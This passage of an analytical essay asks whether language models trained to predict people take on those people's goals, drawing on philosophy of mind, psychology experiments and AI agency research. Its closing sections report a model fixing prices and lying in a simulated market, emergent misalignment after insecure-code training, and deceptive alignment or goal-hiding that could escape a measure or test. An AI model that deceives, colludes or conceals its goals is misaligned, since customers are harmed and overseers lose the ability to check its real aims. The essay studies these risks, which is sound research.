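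*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) added explicit inverse planning to a language model and tested it on stories about people searching an apartment for an object. The combined system was better than GPT-4 alone at inferring what the people were looking for, especially after their beliefs had changed. GPT-4's own computation therefore didn't provide the full benefit of inverse planning, though newer models may do better.

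Andreas also expected a network's fixed depth to limit how well it could imitate planners. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a theoretical result that next-token training should in effect teach models to plan whole sequences, but notes that experiments have mostly found short-term planning.

We therefore have fairly good evidence that models infer what kind of person is writing and what people in a text believe, and that they use at least some of this information. We have much less evidence that they plan towards the goals they infer. A direct test would find a model's estimate of an author's unstated goal, change it, and check whether the predicted text switches to steps that serve the new goal in an unfamiliar situation. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does part of this with simulated agents. It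 edits a model's estimate of an agent's mental state, sets the simulated agent to the edited state, and checks whether the agent pursues the goal the model predicts. But that model has separate, built-in channels for mental states, whereas a language model would have to develop them through training on text.

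## What human mind-reading and acting suggest

People predict planners every day, and both sides of the dispute can cite this as evidence. A chess player who predicts an opponent's reply by working out the opponent's best move is using their own ability to plan, which fits the inner optimizer view. But the player doesn't start wanting the opponent to win, which fits the contained planning view. How strongly such cases support either view depends on how people make these predictions, which philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about for forty years.

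### Running one's own decisions offline

Simulation theory holds that people predict others by running their own decision-making on pretend inputs. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a modern version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed the theory at length in *Simulating Minds* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Frank, who is standing outside a café. He wants a beer and believes the café sells it, so he decides to go in. To predict this, you imagine having Frank's desire and belief, and your own decision-making produces a pretend decision to go in, which you attribute to Frank. You don't walk into the café yourself because your decision-making is running offline, meaning its output doesn't lead to action.

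Predicting someone's decision counts as simulation in this sense only if the imagined decision resembles the real one and comes from mental processes that people normally use to make their own decisions. Someone who reached the same prediction by reasoning from detailed knowledge of psychology would not be simulating Frank.

Simulation theorists disagree about what happens next. In Goldman's account, you notice what kind of mental state the simulation has produced and then judge that the other person is in that state. Gordon thinks this is often unnecessary, because if you imagine being Mr Tees so thoroughly that "I" refers to him, you are already representing his state of mind. Without a separate step that assigns the decision to Mr Tees, only the imagined change of viewpoint keeps the two of you apart.

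The main argument for the theory is that people already need decision-making machinery, so they can use it to predict others without also learning how decisions work. Some experimental evidence supports this kind of reuse. Picturing a scene activates some of the brain areas used for seeing, and patients whose brain damage makes them ignore the left side of what they see also leave out the left side of scenes they imagine. People with Huntington's disease, which damages the brain, have trouble both feeling disgust and recognizing it in faces, even though they can see the faces and know what disgust is.

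But these findings concern vision and emotion, not planning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little direct evidence that people reuse their belief-forming machinery for imagined beliefs. Heal pointed out that the mind might contain two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real decisions and one for imagined ones. The usual reply is that a single mechanism would be more economical, and that people's real beliefs and desires influence their imagined decisions, which would be hard to explain if the mechanisms were separate.

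### Applying a theory of minds

Theory-theory holds that people predict others by applying generalizations about minds, mostly without being aware of them. One such generalization is that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. If you know that a friend wants a newspaper and thinks the corner shop sells them, you can infer that the friend will go there. Some theory-theorists think children develop these generalizations by testing and revising hypotheses, as scientists do. Others think much of the theory is innate.

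The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can calculate the plane's behaviour from the laws of aerodynamics, or build a model of the plane and test it. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as the model.

Some predictions need general knowledge. You can't work out what a drug will do to someone's mood by imagining having taken it, unless you already know its effects. Heal accepts this and limits simulation to cases where one thought gives a reason for the next, as when someone calls a restaurant because they want sushi and know its number. But simulation theorists can argue that rules are not enough. You may know that finding a dollar makes a boy happy, but you can think of situations in which it would upset him, perhaps by imagining yourself in his place.

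Daniel Dennett argued that simulation is a form of theorizing. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on his knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble each other in a way they don't resemble bridges, so a person can run the relevant mental process instead of describing it. Frank Jackson objected that this requires a theory that people are alike. But simulation works if people are in fact alike, even if the person simulating has no theory that they are.

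Most researchers now think that people both simulate other minds and apply a theory about them, but the evidence doesn't show how much each method contributes. That uncertainty affects the question of whether prediction requires planning less than it might seem to, because applying a theory can require planning too. The generalization that people do what they believe will get them what they want, like Dennett's intentional stance, spares the predictor from planning only when the action is obvious or already familiar. Theory-theory therefore gives the shortcut view only limited support.

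### When the predictor's own mind leaks in

To simulate someone who differs from you, you have to keep your own beliefs and preferences out of the simulation, which philosophers call quarantine. If an acquaintance is about to vote and you strongly prefer candidate A, imagining yourself in the polling booth will lead you to predict a vote for A. To do better, you have to suppress your own preference and imagine having your acquaintance's. This takes effort, so simulation theory predicts that people will often attribute their own thoughts and wishes to others.

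*The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) reported a failure of this kind in adults. Participants read about a girl called Vicki who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the four containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Some participants read that the violin was now in the red container, while others read only that it was in another container. All of them then estimated the chance that Vicki would look in each container first.

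Vicki knows equally little in both versions, so the two groups should have given the same answers. But those who knew the violin was in the red container put the chance that she would look there at 34% on average, while the others put it at 23%. They also gave the blue container, where she had left it, 59% instead of 71%. A third group read that the violin was in a purple container, which stood somewhere else, and this made no significant difference to their ratings. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge biases them when it points to a place where Vicki might plausibly look.

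The original groups had only about 50 people each, and later results have been mixed. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran the experiment seven times with 3,074 people in total. They measured the effect as d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). It was 0.47 in the original study and 0.20 across the seven new experiments. In the largest of these, the average ratings for the red container were 22% and 17%. A study of the original size would have had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.20. They count their result as a failure to replicate.

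They also doubt that the test measures what it is supposed to. In one experiment, people who knew the violin was in the purple container gave the red one 31%, compared with 22% from people who didn't know where it was. People who read nothing about anyone moving the violin gave it 29%. Knowing that the violin was in the red container can't explain either higher rating.

In *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, Farrar and Ostojić (2018) found a somewhat larger effect (overall d of about 0.31) in three experiments with 1,308 people. They also list four other successful replications that used Birch and Bloom's method. But a student project recorded in FORRT's online atlas of replications, under the entry *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, did not find the effect. The bias is probably real, but it may change people's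 estimates by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

Farrar and Ostojić mainly wanted to know whether the bias is weaker when people think about someone unlike themselves. An earlier German study had found the bias when participants thought about a German girl but not a Turkish one. In Farrar and Ostojić's largest experiment, with 744 white British and American participants, it was about as strong for a West African character as for one from the participants' own group. It was also about as strong for a dog when the story put the dog behind a window, where it couldn't smell the hidden ball. So people's own knowledge seems to affect their predictions even about characters who don't resemble them much.

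Young children may have more trouble with this. In the classic version of the task, three-year-olds usually fail to predict that someone will look for a ball where she left it, while four-year-olds usually succeed. Ghrear and Baimel report that three-year-olds were as accurate as five- and six-year-olds when the task kept their own knowledge from interfering. This suggests younger children can understand false beliefs but struggle to set aside what they know.

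Simulation theorists treat such errors as evidence for their view, but theory-theorists can explain them too. Someone applying a generalization about belief and action would make the same mistake if they used their own belief about the violin instead of Vicki's. The experiments also concern how people's own knowledge affects their predictions, while the inner optimizer view is about goals. Farrar and Ostojić cite a finding that comes a little closer to goals, which is that American adults attribute their own cold and thirst to other people, though only to people similar to themselves.

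### When the character affects the actor

A predictor could acquire the goals of the people it predicts only if modelling someone made the modeller more like them. Acting seems a good place to look for this effect, because many actors try to think as their characters do.

Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned the brains of 15 university-trained actors while they silently answered questions such as whether they would go to a party uninvited. In one scan, each actor answered as Romeo or Juliet. In the others, they answered as themselves, as themselves with a British accent, or on behalf of a close friend, whom they referred to as "he" or "she". The actors had rehearsed the balcony scene and practised improvising answers in character. Afterwards, they gave an average rating of 7.5 out of 10 for how fully they had been in character during the scan.

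When the actors answered as Romeo or Juliet, they had less activity in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, than when they answered as themselves. Researchers associate this area with thinking about oneself, and Brown and colleagues suggest that acting may involve a "loss of self". The precuneus, further back in the brain, was more active when the actors answered in character than in any other condition. Brown and colleagues suggest that this may reflect attention divided between the actor and the character.

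The accent condition makes the first result hard to interpret. Actors who were told to remain themselves and give their own answers in a British accent showed a similar but weaker pattern of reduced activity. Unless an accent can displace someone's goals, reduced activity in these areas doesn't measure how far a character's goals have replaced the actor's. Brown and colleagues also note that the actors had to invent answers for Romeo and Juliet but were familiar with their own, which might account for some of the difference.

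The study was the first of its kind, and Brown and colleagues say others need to replicate it. It measured the actors' brain activity while they were in character but didn't test whether they wanted anything different afterwards. The actors answered silently, so the researchers also couldn't check what they decided on behalf of their characters.

Some actors say a role stayed with them after the play closed, and some novelists say their characters act on their own. These reports may accurately describe how the work feels, but a character can surprise a novelist without changing what the novelist wants. To show that people adopt a character's goals, researchers would have to measure people's own choices before and after they play a part or read a story from the character's point of view. They would also need to compare any change with that in people who only learned the same facts about the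 character.

### What carries over to a trained predictor

The argument that simulation is economical depends on people already having a planner, whereas a network trained only to predict has to learn one. Heal and Goldman thought one person can simulate another without a theory because the two are alike, but a network doesn't start out resembling the people it predicts. So even if people predict each other mainly by simulation, we can't infer that a network will. A defender of the inner optimizer view needs a different reason to think simulation is economical for a network, such as the bits it saves by sharing one planner across many authors.

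People also have goals before they simulate anyone, as when a voter's existing preference distorts a prediction about an acquaintance. A network trained only to predict starts with no preferences, so people's failures to quarantine their own mental states give little reason to expect goals of the network's own to distort its forecasts. Those failures give more reason to expect knowledge to leak into its forecasts, because a network does have information that a character lacks. Given the story about the barista whose coworker had secretly swapped the milk, Mistral often answered as if she knew about the swap.

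Training also corrects such leaks much more consistently than everyday life does. Suppose Vicki would look in the red container 23% of the time, and a predictor gave it 34%. If we score only whether she looks there, the error would add about 0.04 bits to the predictor's average loss per prediction. A person might never notice an error that small, but training on enough similar cases would steadily push a network to remove it.

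Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a system able to reason about people's optimization could reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. Human simulation shows that one mechanism may be able to do both jobs, but people start by making their own decisions and later reuse that mechanism to predict other people's. They are therefore not an example of a predictor that came to pursue goals of its own.

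However, the comparison with actors is also less reassuring for the contained planning view because a network lacks prior goals. An actor who plays a murderer has a life and plans to return to after the performance. A network trained only to predict has no such plans to compete with the goals it represents. If further training rewarded it for pursuing some goal, we couldn't assume it would resist as an actor would.

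Byrnes stresses another difference, which is that people imitate because they want to, while a pretrained network can imitate without such a motive. Skilful imitation is therefore weaker evidence of a motive in a network than in a person. The contrast isn't perfect, since people sometimes seem to act on what they expect instead of what they want, as when a frightened driver steers towards the obstacle they are staring at.

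But what a person wants also limits what they do with a simulation. Yudkowsky's actress can portray someone's mistakes without making them in her own life, partly because she doesn't want to make them. A pretrained network has no similar restraint, so a predicted action stays a prediction only if nobody connects the network to something that can carry it out. The human case therefore supports the claim that working out someone's plans doesn't require sharing their goals, but it gives much less reason to expect a network's simulated decisions to remain harmless once it has tools.

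## What separates representing a goal from pursuing it

Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is about whether a model that predicts people takes on their motives. Doomimir, a speaker who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. You need to know what the drinkers know, and being drunk would only make predicting harder. Doomimir adds that an actress can play a character without sharing the character's motives, so a model that predicts nice people need not be nice.

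Simplicia, who is more hopeful, tries the same argument on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The argument would imply that a network can predict the answers to these sums without doing modular arithmetic, which is false. Researchers who looked inside small transformers trained on these sums found that they place the numbers on a circle and add them much as one counts forward on a clock. Doomimir replies that arithmetic is different because "there's nothing besides the knowledge to not implement".

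### What a computation does and what it is for

Both characters are right about their own examples. Doing modular arithmetic just means giving the right output for each input, so anything that perfectly predicts the answers to all possible sums is doing it. Being trustworthy also depends on a person's reasons for acting. Doomimir mentions a con man who repays a $5 loan so that you will lend him more. An honest borrower would also have repaid it, but for a different reason.

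Drunkenness is a slightly misleading comparison because it requires alcohol, which computation can't supply. Having a goal may require only computation that is connected to the rest of a system in the right way. Suppose two machines in the hedge maze run the same program to find the quickest way to the café. One uses the result to print the odds that a walker will turn left, and the other uses it to steer a cart. Only the second machine is heading for the café, even though both have computed the same route.

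A network that could predict a good planner's choice in every situation could also produce good plans, whether it found them by search or by some shortcut. But it would not necessarily have the planner's goal, since it could use the same plan to predict the planner, to stop the planner or to carry out the plan. Step 4 of the argument therefore needs a premise about what the network does with its plans.

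Training only checks a sample of inputs, and the purpose of a computation may affect what a system does on the rest. Simplicia objects that an actress who only pretends to be drunk and one who has been drinking are equally safe, provided that the first never drops the role. If we knew that she never would, the purpose of the computation wouldn't matter for safety, because two systems that gave the same outputs for every possible input would be equally safe. But testing a sample of inputs doesn't tell us that.

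### The shopper and the detective

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between beliefs, which are supposed to match the world, and desires, which the world is supposed to match. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* cites Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle for this difference in "direction of fit". Thompson's (1998) encyclopedia entry *Intention* describes an example from Anscombe's book of the same name, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he changes what is in the basket, whereas the detective would correct a mismatch by changing his list.

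Like the detective, a network in training is corrected when its forecast is wrong. If a tenant's next word differs from the forecast, gradient descent changes the network, not the word. The trained network does something similar within a text, since each new word changes its later forecasts. It may represent the tenant's goal of getting the boiler fixed, but if the landlord refuses, the network only has to predict what the tenant will write next.

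This test is harder to apply when the network writes the letter itself, because there is no independent text for its output to mismatch. We have to check something outside the text, such as whether the boiler works. A model that writes as the tenant and reads the landlord's replies will probably send a second letter after a refusal, as the shopper would. But a pure predictor will give up when tenants usually give up, even if the boiler is still broken and a third letter would work.

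Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject this way of defining the two states. One difficulty is that the metaphor of fit needs explaining. Suppose I want the boiler to work tomorrow and believe that it will. If it doesn't, the world has failed to match both my desire and my belief. The mismatch is the same, so the difference between the two states must lie in what each leads me to do.

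### What the representation causes

On functional accounts, a state is a goal because of its role in the system, such as steering action. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several such accounts to language agents, which combine a language model with a memory of written sentences. On one account, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, desiring something means having an internal representation of it with the right causal powers. The paper argues that language agents meet this condition because the sentences in an agent's memory have meanings and directly affect its behaviour. It acknowledges that philosophers who require a more human-like internal organization may disagree.

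A representation of a goal can affect behaviour without amounting to pursuit of that goal. A predictor's representation of the tenant's goal affects its outputs, and a detective's belief about what a burglar wants affects what the detective does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that desire also requires a disposition to act. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

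A predictor of the tenant is instead disposed to write what the tenant would write, which matters when the tenant is mistaken. Suppose the tenant always cites a law that Parliament has repealed, and the network's other outputs mention the repeal. Even if its representation of the tenant's goal is the same in both cases, the network will cite the repealed law if it is predicting the tenant and the current law if it is trying to get the boiler mended.

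Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. They think the evidence on dispositions to act is inconclusive, although chatbots' behaviour in games suggests that they make plans to achieve goals.

### Goals as a way of predicting a system

Dennett's intentional stance is both a method of prediction and an account of what it is to have a goal. On this account, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it is a good way to predict its behaviour, and its internal workings don't directly matter.

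While a network writes as the tenant, we can predict its output well by assuming that it wants the boiler mended. That assumption stops working when the network writes the landlord's reply, which we predict better by assuming that it wants to avoid the expense. Accuracy is the only goal that helps us predict the network's output across many texts, and attributing that goal tells us no more than calling the network an accurate predictor. Dennett's account therefore seems to attribute the tenant's and landlord's goals to the characters, and at most a goal of accuracy to the network.

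Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, likewise attribute goals more readily to a model's characters, including the helpful assistant that users talk to, than to the model itself. But they also describe how the whole system might have a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns a simple routine that switches between characters until the user likes one. Even if none of the characters cares about engagement, assuming that the system is trying to keep users engaged would predict its behavior well.

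Attributing goals to a language model is harder than attributing them to an animal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we may know neither its goals nor its beliefs. In ordinary conversation, we also can't check what the model says against what it does, because it only talks. When a model writes and runs software, we have more actions to check.

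### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for whether a system is an agent. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

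0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four. The two chances swap, so a mouse that has learned about the ice should choose left. If it does, this is evidence that it was choosing right in order to get the cheese. The experimenters can also make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

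Whether a system is an agent can depend on whether we count the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that a network trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training ends, because its parameters no longer change, but that the training process is.

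Here is how the test applies to a tenant and a network that predicts tenants:

| System | What changes | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant | Phone calls start to work better than letters | Yes, once the tenant finds out |
| The finished network | Someone starts sending its forecasts to the landlord | No |
| The network and its training on fixed texts | Someone starts sending its forecasts to the landlord | No |
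| The network and its training on fixed texts | A new scoring rule rewards different forecasts | Yes |
| The network and reinforcement learning that rewards repairs | Phone calls start to work better than letters | Yes |

If we count training as part of the system, a text predictor is an agent with respect to its score but not with respect to boilers, because its forecasts can't change the texts it learns from. With reinforcement learning on the results of letters, the training process would also adapt to what happens to boilers.

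A finished language model is more flexible than a thermostat, though. Kenton and colleagues note that we can easily tell people that their actions will have new effects, and we can also put this kind of information in a language model's prompt. If a prompt says that the landlord ignores letters, the model may predict that the tenant will phone instead. But this only shows that the model can predict how the tenant would adapt. To test whether the model itself adapts, we could add to the prompt that someone will mend a boiler in another building whenever the model forecasts the word "yes". This shouldn't change a pure predictor's forecasts, because the repair doesn't affect which word comes next.

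The test also depends on which variables the researchers include. If they leave out the cheese, they may conclude that the mouse values being on the right for its own sake.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They model how a system would behave if it pursued a given goal with some degree of competence, and choose the degree that best fits its actual behaviour. The score is

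(average log-probability of its choices under this model) − (average log-probability under random guessing)

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives this choice a probability of 0.8, and its average loss is 0.72 bits. Random guessing loses 1 bit, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit.

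MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for a goal it can't affect. A network that predicts tenants' letters from an old archive therefore scores zero for getting those tenants' boilers mended, however much planning it does on their behalf. If someone connects the same network to an email account and its letters lead to repairs, its score for repairs can rise above zero even though nothing inside it has changed. The score depends on the environment as well as the system, so it can't show whether the network had a goal before anyone connected it.

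We also can't avoid this problem by measuring the network's goals for its own text. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that we would learn little about a language model from this calculation.

Another theorem suggests that the measure would have trouble detecting deceptive alignment. If a system's choices can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. Suppose a network predicts well during training only as a means to gaining influence later, and it can gain that influence only by achieving a low loss. It will score at least as high for some goal about its loss as for any goal about influence. An honest predictor would also score highly for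 the goal of achieving a low loss.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and such goals are generally hard to tell apart. The calculation is also more complicated for two mice than for one, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do. They conclude that these measures only show how well a formal model fits a system.

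Experiments seem unable to identify one exact description of a goal, but they can often answer a narrower question. For example, we can test whether a network's forecasts change when those forecasts would affect a boiler, without deciding whether any goal it has concerns one boiler or all of them.

### What training selects for

People often confuse what a system's training rewarded with what the finished system does. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues against calling language models "just" next-token predictors for this reason. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem usually isn't thinking about either. A monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution optimized his brain for reproduction. Alexander adds that brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, so people are predictors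 in the same sense as language models.

If Alexander is right, the fact that developers trained a network to predict doesn't show that it has no goals, or that accuracy is its only goal. This removes one easy argument for the contained planning view, but it doesn't show that the network has acquired other goals. Evolution selected people by the results of their behaviour, which resembles reinforcement learning more than training to predict fixed texts. The monk is therefore better evidence about models trained with reinforcement learning than about pure predictors.

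In Davis's dialogue, Doomimir says that expecting a nice character to take control of a network is like expecting your beliefs about what your boss wants to take control of your brain. Simplicia answers that this assumes an agent that existed before training and merely has beliefs about the character, but a language model doesn't start out as such an agent. Doomimir's comparison therefore doesn't show that a trained network has goals separate from the ones it represents.

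A represented goal might also become the network's own. A scenario on the LessWrong page for *The persona selection model* describes a network that has learned to simulate many authors, taking whatever a text reveals about its author as input. Further training then fixes some of those inputs, so that the network always simulates the same helpful assistant. The assistant's goals then affect almost everything the network writes, so on a functional account it is hard to say why they aren't the network's goals.

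### When someone acts on the output

The distinction may seem unimportant once someone connects a predictor to tools. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked to maximize a simulated business's profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. In a real market, customers would lose the same amount whether the goal belonged to the model or to a character it was playing. A predictor with an email account that writes as a determined tenant might also pass most of the tests above, since it would try again after a refusal and switch to phone calls if the replies showed that letters didn't work. We could reasonably call the model, its prompt and its tools together an agent.

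Whether the goal is the model's own or only the tenant's can still affect what the model does next. Suppose we ask the same model to write the landlord's side of the correspondence. A model that only represents the tenant's goal will argue as a real landlord would, while one that is pursuing repairs may write landlords who give in too easily. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* suggests that something like this may have happened in one of the experiments in *The Persona Selection Model*, where Claude's character seemed to steer a text towards an outcome it preferred even outside its own part of the conversation. This is only one interpretation, and Claude's training went beyond prediction.

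The best evidence that the reasons behind behavior matter comes from training experiments. Researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. When they changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what the code implies about its author. They explain that someone who secretly writes insecure code is probably malicious, while someone who writes it on request is just following instructions. The experiments show that the motives a model represents can affect how it generalizes, but not that the model has motives apart from those of the character it portrays.

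Developers can sometimes find out which goal a system has learned by varying its training. Simplicia mentions an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right end of a video game level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still went right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to teach it to go to the coin. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that failure, as developers would need to do with a system too powerful to test safely. The fix also works only if the agent isn't hiding its goal. An agent that understood the test could go to the coin during training for the same reason the con man repays the $5.
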